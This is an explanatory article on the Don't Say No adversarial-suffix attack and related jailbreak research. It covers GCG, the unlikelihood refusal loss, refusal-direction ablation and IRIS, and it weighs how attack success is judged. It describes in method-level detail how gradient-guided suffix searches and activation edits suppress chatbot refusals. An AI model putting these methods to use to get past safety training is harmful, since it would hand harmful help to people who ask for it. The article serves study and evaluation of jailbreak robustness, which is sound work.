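# Don't Say No (DSN): an adversarial suffix attack that suppresses refusals

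## Adversarial suffixes before April 2024 and the doubts about their target

Don't Say No (DSN) is an attack on chatbots built on large language models. It uses a computer search to find an adversarial suffix, which is a string that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model answer instead of refusing. Researchers call any input with that effect a jailbreak. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the search procedure of an earlier attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), but changes its objective. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply agreeably. DSN also tries to make refusal phrases unlikely. The paper has three versions, from April 2024, October 2024 and July 2025, and their methods and numbers differ.

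### Next-token probabilities and refusals

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $H$ tokens, given an input $x$, is therefore a product:

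$$p(y_{1:H}\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$, measures how badly the model's probabilities $q$ fit a desired distribution $p$. If only one token counts as right, the formula reduces to $-\log q$ for that token, which is about 0.1 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The cross-entropy of a phrase is the sum of the values for its tokens. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the cross-entropy on large amounts of text. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the input to lower the cross-entropy of a phrase they choose.

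Training on text alone does not produce refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, and 68.6% of its replies were harmful. None of the safety-trained chat version's replies were. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on example replies and on people's preferences between replies. The resulting refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Google's Gemma-7B with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Some safety training has since changed. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give partial, harmless help where earlier models would usually have refused outright. Most of the models discussed here are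 of the earlier kind.

GCG and DSN both need white-box access to find a suffix, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute any probability or gradient. Once the suffix is found, anyone can test it on a closed chatbot through black-box access, which only allows them to send text and read the replies.

### How GCG finds a suffix

In mid-2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that existing automatic search methods for text had limited success against aligned chat models. This could mean either that the models were robust or that the attacks were too weak to test their robustness. A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its success showed that, for the models they tried, the earlier attacks had been too weak.

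GCG leaves the harmful request as it is, appends a run of placeholder tokens and changes only those. The search tries to make the reply begin with an agreement that repeats the request, of the form "Sure, here is how to ...". With $x$ for the whole input and $y^{\star}$ for that opening, GCG minimizes the target loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y^{\star}\mid x)$$

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a reply rather than the full harmful answer for two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, and the one chosen as the target may be far from the most likely. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. They were also wary of targeting only the word "Sure", because a suffix can make that word more likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Repeating the request in the opening ties the reply to the request.

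Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot adjust a suffix by small amounts the way an attack on an image adjusts pixels. Testing every replacement at every position would find the best single swap, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and each test requires running the model. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist swaps. It represents each suffix token as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and differentiates the target loss with respect to that vector. This gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry replaced the token. The estimate is rough because a swap is a large change, so GCG draws a random batch from the promising swaps, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

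An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically to GCG but chooses one position before each step and tries swaps only there. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix from AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% of held-out requests, compared with 84% for one from GCG.

Those two figures are for universal suffixes, single strings meant to work on many different requests. To find one, GCG adds up the gradients and losses over several training requests, and adds a new request only once the current suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues trained on 25 requests and tested on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, a less guarded open model, the attack succeeded on 98% of the test requests. Oddly, suffixes tailored to one request at a time did worse on Llama-2, at 56%. Suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones, to varying degrees. With several suffixes tried on each request, the attack succeeded on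 86.6% of requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

### Why a model that has begun to agree tends to continue

The target loss covers only the opening of the reply, so the attack relies on the model continuing as it began. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced this tendency to pretraining. In ordinary text, a refusal seldom follows the start of compliance, so a model that has begun to comply is unlikely to then refuse.

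Qi and colleagues found that safety training does little to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun. They compared how safety-trained models and their base models predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained model finish, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Conversely, when they forced the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

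They call this condition shallow safety alignment and count suffix attacks among the exploits it explains. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the general claim.

### Counting successes

Papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge varies between papers. Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and noted that this may take human judgment. Refusal matching, the automatic check that spread from their work, is cruder. It counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) has about thirty entries, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and the single word "illegal".

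Most of the results below use AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions built by Zou and colleagues. They count 500 entries, while later papers describe a version with 520. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Of the harmful requests, 55 are original and 18 come from AdvBench. The paper also reports that refusal matching agreed with human experts on only 56% of 300 test cases, so any ASR based on refusal matching alone needs caution.

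### One opening for many possible answers

Zou and colleagues' objection to using a full answer as the target also applies, in a weaker form, to their own target, "Sure, here is", because a harmful answer can begin in many other ways. A suffix might make another compliant opening likely and still score badly on the target loss. It might also make this exact opening likely without producing a harmful answer. In their own transfer experiment, the loss flattened out in the second half of a run while success on closed models began to fall, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

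Zhou and colleagues state the doubt explicitly in the October 2024 version of the DSN paper. An attack on an image classifier has the clear goal of producing a wrong label, but a jailbreak has no single goal because there are many kinds of harmful behavior and many reasonable responses to each. They argue that refusals are much more constrained and predictable, which makes avoiding them a better objective. The uniform refusal openings that Qi and colleagues counted fit that argument well, at least for Llama-2 and the first Gemma models.

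The most direct evidence at the time came from *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, April 2024), which plotted the loss of the candidate suffixes that GCG tried during a run against Llama-2-7B-Chat and marked which ones worked. Some low-loss suffixes failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded. Standard GCG keeps only the lowest-loss suffix, so it discards those other successful ones. In the failures that Liao and Sun examined, most of the loss came from the first token of the target, a problem that the later DSN paper calls token shift.

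Liao and Sun then kept every candidate suffix and tried them all. On 30 AdvBench requests, the ASR rose from 20% to about 77%. The comparison favors the new procedure, which counted a request as broken if any of thousands of attempts succeeded, while standard GCG had only one attempt. Still, the result shows that the search had been passing over suffixes that worked, though not that the loss is useless. Liao and Sun say that a lower loss gave a suffix a better chance of working.

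Later work has tested the target more directly by changing it while keeping the search fixed. In January 2025, Hua and Wei's *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* replaced GCG's usual opening with the single word "Hypothetically", and the ASR on Llama-2 dropped from 42% to 20%. They sampled 16 responses to each of 50 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if at least one response was harmful. As a share of all responses, success fell from 16.1% to 6.5%. GCG's results therefore depend heavily on a target chosen by hand. The experiment is less informative about which targets are good, because "Hypothetically" drops the repetition of the request that Zou and colleagues had thought important, and it can easily begin a refusal, as in the Llama-2 response "Hypothetically I cannot fulfill your request", which Hua and Wei show.

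Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, noticed that Llama-3 often starts a reply with "Here" but rarely with "Sure". Shortening the target to match gave lower losses and more successes, and openings selected for each model raised GCG's ASR on Llama-3 from about 15% to 70% or more. They also labeled 800 attacked responses by hand and found that outright refusals became rarer as the loss on the original target fell, but incomplete and off-topic answers replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Even when they forced the model to begin with the target opening, most answers failed.

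This last finding supports the complaint about GCG's target, but the mix of failures differs between models. Llama-2 still refused outright in most cases, whereas Gemma-2 rarely did and gave useless answers instead. Suppressing refusals, as DSN does, addresses the first problem but would not obviously help with the second.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call GCG's objective inconsistent because improving it need not improve the attack. In their example, Gemma 1.1 7B gave the target opening a probability above 60% but then completed the answer harmlessly. They replaced the fixed opening with a judge model's score of the target model's sampled responses, kept the rest of GCG, and roughly doubled its ASR on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Plain GCG looks weak on newer models. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports a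 0% ASR for it on Llama-3-8B, though a one-hour compute limit may have been too tight.

### Refusal suppression by hand

Both the idea of attacking the refusal and the name predate 2024. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues used "refusal suppression" for a prompt that anyone could type. It tells the model to answer under rules that exclude the usual ways of declining, such as apologies, disclaimers and words like "cannot" and "unable". On 32 harmful requests, this worked 25% of the time against GPT-4 and 16% against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and zero without an attack. When Wei and colleagues inverted the rules to encourage apologies, no request succeeded on either model, which suggests that the attack worked because of what the rules said.

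Their explanation is close to DSN's premise: a model trained to follow instructions lowers the probability of the tokens that start typical refusals, and once an answer has started it tends to continue. The hand-written prompt lowers that probability with a plain-language instruction, which needs only black-box access but works only as far as the model follows it. DSN puts a list of refusal phrases in the loss function instead of the prompt, then swaps suffix tokens to make those phrases less probable, even if the resulting string means nothing to a reader. This search requires the model's weights, and the model can still refuse in words that are not on the list.

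## April 2024: a loss that lowers the probability of refusal phrases

The first version of the DSN paper, from April 2024, leaves GCG's search as it was and adds a second term to the loss that the search minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSN}}(x)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(x)$$

The target loss is the same as GCG's. The refusal loss increases with the probability the model assigns to the words in certain refusal phrases. The weight α (alpha) sets how much the refusal loss counts relative to the target loss. When α is zero, DSN is identical to GCG.

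### Adding up the refusal loss

Zhou and colleagues train against a list of seven refusal phrases. A refusal can come after a few words of agreement as well as at the start, so the loss covers each phrase at every place where it could fit. Picture a window as long as the phrase, which starts at the first token of the response and moves along one token at a time. A two-token phrase has nine such places in a stretch of ten tokens. The refusal loss sums a penalty $U$ over all phrases $r$ in the list $R$ and all starting positions $i$:

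$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(x)=\sum_{r\in R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{H-|r|+1}U(r,i),\qquad U(r,i)=-\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log\bigl(1-q_{i+j-1}(r_j)\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the number of response tokens the loss covers, $|r|$ is the length of the phrase in tokens, and $q_k(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ at position $k$. The penalty on each token, $-\log(1-q)$, is the unlikelihood loss.

This form of the loss has some side effects. It does not penalize a refusal that begins after position $H$. It also penalizes tokens individually, so if the list contains "I cannot", the loss discourages the word "I" at every position the window covers, even in sentences that aren't refusals. A word that appears in several listed phrases is counted several times.

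The refusal loss is a smooth function of the model's output probabilities, so GCG's method of shortlisting swaps by gradient works on the combined loss without changes. The refusal loss also adds little computing time, because the model runs needed for the target loss already produce a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position. Zhou and colleagues timed five runs of each attack and found almost no difference, 60.42 hours against 60.89.

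### Why not negate the cross-entropy?

The unlikelihood loss has a lower limit of zero. Zhou and colleagues rejected a more obvious loss for refusal tokens, $\log q$, because it goes to minus infinity as the token's probability $q$ approaches zero. That loss is GCG's cross-entropy with the sign flipped, since GCG makes its target likely by minimizing $-\log q$ for each token. The table compares the unlikelihood loss with $\log q$ for a single refusal token (the slopes are with respect to $q$).

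| Probability $q$ | $-\log(1-q)$ | Slope | $\log q$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 10 | −0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | −2.30 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 | −6.91 | 1,000 |

Lowering the token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces both quantities by about 2.2. But the unlikelihood loss is steepest when the refusal is likely, which is when the attacker most needs to change it. Once the probability is down to 0.1, this loss can fall by only another 0.11.

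$\log q$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Going from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers it by another 4.6, although a refusal at that position was already improbable. The target loss rises by the same amount when the probability of a token in the desired opening drops from 1 to 0.01. With equal weights, the search could therefore ruin the opening without raising the total loss, by making one unlikely refusal token a hundred times less likely.

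The unlikelihood loss comes from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), which used it to reduce repetition by language models of the time. When one model generated text by choosing the most likely token at each step, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Welleck and colleagues added the unlikelihood loss to the ordinary training loss as a penalty on tokens that had already appeared in the text, multiplied by a coefficient they also called α. They used the penalty to adjust the model's weights, while DSN keeps the weights fixed and uses the same penalty to choose the tokens of a suffix.

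Their analysis of the gradient applies in part to DSN. It concerns the raw scores that a model assigns to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The gradient lowers the unwanted token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the effect weakens as the token becomes less likely. When α is 1 and the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5, the gradient also raises the score of every other token in the vocabulary. Similarly, DSN's refusal loss makes refusals less likely without favoring any particular alternative, so the target loss has to direct the model toward a specific kind of response.

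### The weight α

This is why α cannot be arbitrarily large. Zhou and colleagues found that values above 100 produced text that avoided the refusal words without answering the request.

This is unsurprising, because at α = 100 a refusal token with a probability of 5% adds about 5.1 to the loss, while a token of the desired opening with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The search can then achieve nearly all of its improvement by reducing the remaining probability of refusal tokens, and a suffix that makes the model change the subject or write nonsense does that as well as one that makes it comply. Zou and colleagues had much the same worry when they decided against using "Sure" alone as GCG's target.

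Refusal matching cannot detect this failure, so anyone who chose α by refusal matching alone would risk choosing a value that is too high.

### Results on Llama-2 and Vicuna

The April 2024 version compares DSN with GCG on Llama-2 and Vicuna. The figures below are attack success rates in percent after 500 search steps, scored by refusal matching, and ± shows the spread between runs.

| Model | GCG, mean | GCG, best run | DSN, mean | DSN, best run |
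|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 29.8 ± 12.6 | 43 | 47.7 ± 14.7 | 74 |
| Vicuna | 47.4 ± 5.6 | 52 | 57.1 ± 11.8 | 83 |

DSN's best run beats GCG's by 31 points on both models. The means are closer, with gaps of 17.9 points on Llama-2 and 9.7 on Vicuna. The Vicuna gap is smaller than the spread of DSN's runs on that model.

The best runs are a poor basis for comparison because DSN was run with many hyperparameter settings (such as different values of α) and GCG with only one, though Zhou and colleagues gave that setting more trials. Reporting the best of many settings gives a higher number even if their results differ only by luck, and more so if some settings really are better. DSN's best runs exceed its means by about 26 points, while GCG's exceed its means by 13 points on Llama-2 and 5 on Vicuna.

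A later experiment by Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, shows how much selection can improve plain GCG's results. They used GCG to find one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests. When they tried each suffix only on the request it was made for, the ASR on Llama-2 was 34%. Then they tried every suffix on all 50 requests and kept the best one, which reached 88%. Part of the difference was due to chance, since results varied considerably when they restarted GCG with ten different random seeds. Their test requests and judge differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so 88% and 74% are not comparable, but selection can easily produce a difference of 31 points between best runs.

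The means are more convincing because they include bad settings, so if anything they should understate what DSN can do when well tuned. The 17.9-point gap on Llama-2 is some evidence that the refusal loss affects results when success is measured by refusal matching. A cleaner test would have let both attacks try the same number of settings, chosen each attack's best setting on one set of requests, and reported its results on another.

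Six of the seven refusal phrases that Zhou and colleagues used in training are also on the 29-phrase list they used to judge responses, so DSN optimizes part of the test directly, while GCG affects it only indirectly. If a DSN suffix turns "I cannot help with that" into a polite evasion that uses none of the listed phrases, refusal matching records a success. Some of the gain in the table may come from such evasions. Zhou and colleagues knew that refusal matching was weak and rescored the same runs with a vote of three judges.

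Refusal matching can greatly overstate an attack's success, at least in short searches. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports that refusal matching on Llama-2-7B-Chat counted 39% of harmful requests as successes with no suffix, and 76% with a GCG suffix from a 200-step search. The HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to judge whether a response carries out a harmful request, found no successes in either case. The 76% is far above the 29.8% that Zhou and colleagues report for GCG on Llama-2 after a longer search. Differences in the phrase lists and test requests probably account for much of that gap, which is a reason not to compare refusal-matching scores across papers.

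### From refusal phrases to refusal representations

DSN's list of refusal phrases would limit it even with a perfect judge. A list that suits one model may miss another's refusals, since Llama-2 and Gemma open theirs differently. A longer list would catch more wordings, but it would also penalize a larger number of ordinary words. A model trained to give partial, harmless help can also leave out the dangerous part of an answer without using any refusal phrase.

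Later attacks therefore went after the model's internal state instead of its wording. They build on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which appeared soon after the first DSN paper. As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Arditi and colleagues averaged these activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, took the difference, and selected the most effective such vector for each model. They call it the refusal direction. With $\hat r$ for this direction scaled to length one, they removed it from every activation $h$:

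$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

Removing the direction made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

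Arditi and colleagues also checked what an adversarial suffix does to the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions, each alone, with a working suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix. With the working suffix, it was about as weak as for harmless instructions, and the parts of the model that contribute most to it had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This would explain how a suffix can stop refusals in general and not just one wording, though they studied only one suffix on one small model.

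Huang and colleagues turned the finding into a loss for suffix search, which they call IRIS. It has the same two-part form as DSN's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(x)=-(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid x)+\beta\sum_{h}(\hat r^{\top}h)^2$$

The sum is over the activations at the last input token in every layer, and β has the same role as α. The penalty is squared, so its minimum is zero, like that of the unlikelihood loss, and the search can't lower it further once the refusal direction is gone from the activations. For the target $y$, Huang and colleagues replaced "Sure, here is" with the answer the model gives when they remove the refusal direction from its activations.

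On Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 2% of the 50 AdvBench requests, while IRIS, using GCG's search, succeeded on 58%. Most of the gain came from the refusal penalty, since the ASR was already 50% with the usual "Sure, here is" target and equal weights on the two terms. The judge was Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text that does not use a phrase list. Huang and colleagues did tune IRIS, trying five values of β among other choices, but tuning is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because even the best of GCG's 50 suffixes reached only 18% on Llama-3. IRIS's suffixes also transferred better to GPT-4o, a closed model, where the best one succeeded on 22% of held-out requests, compared with 2% for GCG's best.

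The IRIS result is better evidence for DSN's basic idea than the April 2024 results are, because a refusal penalty improved on the target loss according to a judge that does not check for refusal phrases. It does not show that penalizing words would work as well as penalizing the internal direction, and the white-box results include no comparison of IRIS with DSN.

Cakar and colleagues tried the penalty without a target, which resembles DSN with an infinite α. Their suffix search minimized only the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Of several variants, the one that covered all layers and token positions scored highest under refusal matching, at 91%, but the HarmBench classifier counted only 1% of its responses as harmful. The short search may explain this low score better than the lack of a target, because GCG has a target and scored 0% with the same classifier. When Cakar and colleagues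 removed the direction from the activations directly, again without a target, the classifier counted 62% of responses as harmful. Apparently, a suffix can weaken the refusal direction enough to change the model's wording but not enough to make it answer.

One of their variants tests, in another form, the question about negated cross-entropy. It kept pushing the refusal direction's strength below zero, with no floor, and scored 81% under refusal matching. The version that stops at zero scored 84%. With one suffix for each, that difference means little, but removing the floor brought no visible benefit.

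*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also complicates the idea of a single direction. Removing between two and seven directions gave a higher ASR than removing one on each of eight models. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR was 88% with multiple directions removed and 15% with one. On Llama-2-7B, it was 59% and zero, but the zero is hard to interpret because Arditi and colleagues had obtained 22.6% on that model with one direction, and 79.9% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

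*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. In the 8-billion-parameter model, at least three directions had to be removed before the ASR passed 50%. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since removing one direction had been enough in an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

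According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions in its activations and weaken attacks that remove only one. Such training would presumably weaken DSN too, because its list of seven refusal phrases would cover a smaller share of the ways the model refuses.

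## Judging whether an attack succeeded: the three-judge evaluation

Zhou and colleagues scored attacks without relying on a phrase list by taking the majority vote of three judges: a test for contradictions, GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier. They call this method ensemble evaluation. It no longer appears in the abstract of the paper's July 2025 version.

### How refusal matching errs

Suppose a model has learned to refuse a harmless request, such as one for a lemon cake recipe. Under attack, it begins "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake" and then declines in words that are not on the list of refusal phrases. Refusal matching counts this reply as a success. It also counts replies that drift into the history of lemons, or that repeat the opening sentence and never reach the ingredients. GCG and DSN both push the model toward that opening, so a reply that contains nothing else is a natural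 way for them to fail.

The opposite error is also common. A model may give the whole recipe and then add that baking without permission is illegal. If "illegal" is on the list of refusal keywords, refusal matching counts the attack as a failure even though the attacker has the recipe.

The result also depends on how much of the reply the check covers. A reply that first apologizes after 200 tokens counts as a success if the check covers 128 tokens and as a failure if it covers 512 (both lengths appear in the October 2024 version). A longer window catches more late refusals but also more late disclaimers, so neither length is right for every reply.

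Chao and colleagues found that, on their 300 test cases, refusal matching accepted 64.2% of the responses that experts had labeled as not jailbroken and missed 9.1% of those labeled as jailbroken. The 64.2% figure is probably higher than it would be for attacks alone, because 100 of the cases used harmless prompts, and refusal matching counts an ordinary helpful answer as a jailbreak.

### Scoring contradictions

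In many failed attacks, the model's response contradicts itself by agreeing and then declining. Zhou and colleagues look for such contradictions with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI model gives a probability for each of the three outcomes, and the algorithm uses only the probability of contradiction, written $c$ below.

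The algorithm splits a response into sentences $R_1,\dots,R_N$. It scores each sentence against the request $G$, scores each sentence against the next one, and averages each set of scores by length so that long sentences count for more. It then adds the two averages:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,c(G,R_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}v_i\,c(R_i,R_{i+1})$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to one, and so do the weights $v_i$. If $S$ reaches a threshold $T$, the attack has failed. Otherwise it has succeeded.

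Here is an example with invented scores and a threshold of 1. The reply to the cake request is "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake. But I will not explain it, because ovens can cause serious burns." The first sentence has 8 words and the second has 12, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose their contradiction scores against the request are 0.05 and 0.90. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.56. The only pair of neighboring sentences scores 0.95. The total is 1.51, which is above the threshold, so the attack failed. Refusal matching would have counted this reply as a success if its list lacked "I will not".

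Because the averages are weighted by length, one short warning after a long recipe adds little to either of them. The total stays low, and the attack is correctly counted as a success.

However, the method has gaps. If the reply repeats "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake" five times, no sentence contradicts the request or a neighboring sentence, and the total is close to zero. A change of subject can also pass, since unrelated sentences are usually neutral toward each other. NLI also does not measure harm, so a consistent but useless answer gets the same low score as a consistent and dangerous one.

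### GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier and the vote

The other two judges read the request and the response together and decide whether the model did what the attacker wanted. The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama-2-13B fine-tuned for this task. GPT-4 is a general model, so its verdict depends on the instructions in its prompt, which Zhou and colleagues adjusted using responses they had labeled by hand.

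An attack counts as successful if at least two of the three judges accept it. If NLI wrongly accepts a reply that only repeats the opening and contains no answer, the attack still counts as a failure as long as GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier both reject it.

Using GPT-4 makes the scores harder to reproduce, since a closed model costs money to query and its owner can change it. Partly for this reason, Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4 for their own benchmark. The two models had performed about equally well in their test.

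### The check against human labels

Zhou and colleagues labeled 300 responses, used 100 to tune the evaluation and tested it on the other 200. The October 2024 version reports three measures:

| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| NLI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

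Accuracy is the share of responses on which the judge agrees with the human label. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a judge scores a random successful attack above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes, with recall, the share of real successes that the judge accepts:

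$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The ensemble has the highest accuracy and F1, but its lead over the individual judges is very small, and NLI alone has a higher AUROC. A two-point lead in accuracy on 200 responses is four responses. Even if the ensemble was right on exactly four responses that GPT-4 got wrong, and the two agreed on all the rest, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The ensemble's eight-point lead over refusal matching, or 16 responses, is better evidence, but it supports replacing the phrase list more than it supports any particular replacement.

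The three measures can also be used to estimate each judge's errors. For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of successful attacks it accepts and the share of failed attacks it rejects. If AUROC is read this way, the figures roughly fit a test set in which 60% of the attacks had succeeded. A judge that accepted everything would then have an F1 of 0.75, not far below refusal matching's 0.79, so F1 gives lenient judges high scores here. GPT-4 would have accepted about 40% of the failed attacks, the ensemble about a third, and NLI roughly a tenth, but NLI would have missed about a quarter of the real successes. These are estimates from rounded numbers, but they explain how NLI can have the best AUROC and the lowest F1 of the three judges.

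Voting helped so little because the judges tend to be wrong on the same responses. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

The ensemble reached 0.82, which leaves most of the possible gain unrealized.

Zhou and colleagues also computed a Shapley value for each judge, a measure from game theory of how much adding that judge improves the result, averaged over every possible order of adding the judges. The values are 0.110, 0.118 and 0.176, so each judge contributes something. By construction, Shapley values sum to the difference between the result with all the judges and the result with none. These sum to 0.404, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so the full ensemble should have an AUROC of about 0.90, but the table gives 0.79. The values make more sense for a soft vote, which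 the October 2024 version also examines. A soft vote averages the judges' scores instead of counting their verdicts, so it keeps the information about how confident each judge is and avoids ties when only two judges are present. The Shapley values are therefore not evidence about the majority vote that produced the reported success rates.

Zhou and colleagues object that a majority vote gives the judges equal weight, although they do not contribute equally. Learned weights could address that, but 100 tuning responses are a small sample for estimating them.

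### Rescoring the April 2024 runs

On Llama-2, the ensemble gives mean success rates of 31.0% for GCG and 45.6% for DSN. The 14.6-point gap is only slightly smaller than under refusal matching, so DSN's advantage on this model is not just an effect of the phrase list. The best runs reached 46% for GCG and 84% for DSN, but as before, these are the best of many settings.

On Vicuna, the order reverses, with GCG's mean at 91.6% and DSN's at 88.1%. Refusal matching had scored the same runs at 47.4% and 57.1%, so it missed many successes on this model, and more of GCG's than of DSN's. Most likely, Vicuna often answered the request but added a warning, and DSN removed some of those warnings, which raised its score under refusal matching without producing more answers.

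A little algebra shows why this comparison was at risk from the start. Let $p$ be an attack's true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes a judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures it accepts by mistake. The measured rate is

$$\text{ASR}=t\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two attacks, the measured gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by $t-f$. An imperfect judge therefore shrinks the gap but still ranks the attacks correctly as long as $t$ exceeds $f$. If $t$ or $f$ differs between the attacks, the judge may rank them incorrectly. DSN is designed to change the wording that refusal matching depends on, so it changes both $t$ and $f$ for that judge.

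*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity. It argues that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. A precise definition doesn't guarantee a valid measurement. For example, one could define an undesirable response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and count such responses perfectly, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

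The ensemble's error rates also vary with the responses it judges. If it counted a third of all failed attacks as successes, as the labeled test set suggests, then even an attack that never worked would score about 33%, and GCG's 31.0% on Llama-2 would consist entirely of mistakes. That is implausible because Llama-2's failures are mostly flat refusals, which any judge can recognize. The labeled set presumably held more ambiguous failures, so the ensemble's 0.82 accuracy does not carry over to other models and attacks.

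### Later tests of jailbreak judges

Chao and colleagues separately tested two of the three judges. The HarmBench classifier agreed with their experts on 78.3% of cases, close to the 80% that Zhou and colleagues found. GPT-4 agreed on 90.3%, ten points more than in the DSN test, but it was given a different prompt and judged different responses.

The closest match to DSN's own setting is JailbreakQR, one of two datasets used in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). It contains 400 responses to five attacks, including GCG and DSN, on four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. Three people labeled each response. The HarmBench classifier matched their labels on 88.3% of responses. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched on 89.5%. JADES, which breaks the request into weighted sub-questions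 and scores the response on each, matched on 92.3% and misclassified 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The team that developed JADES also built JailbreakQR, so the two may reflect the same assumptions about what success means. However, JADES also came first on the other dataset, which a different group built.

Accuracy can mislead on that second dataset, which leaves out refusals. Only 73 of its 330 responses are successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it labeled successes were failures.

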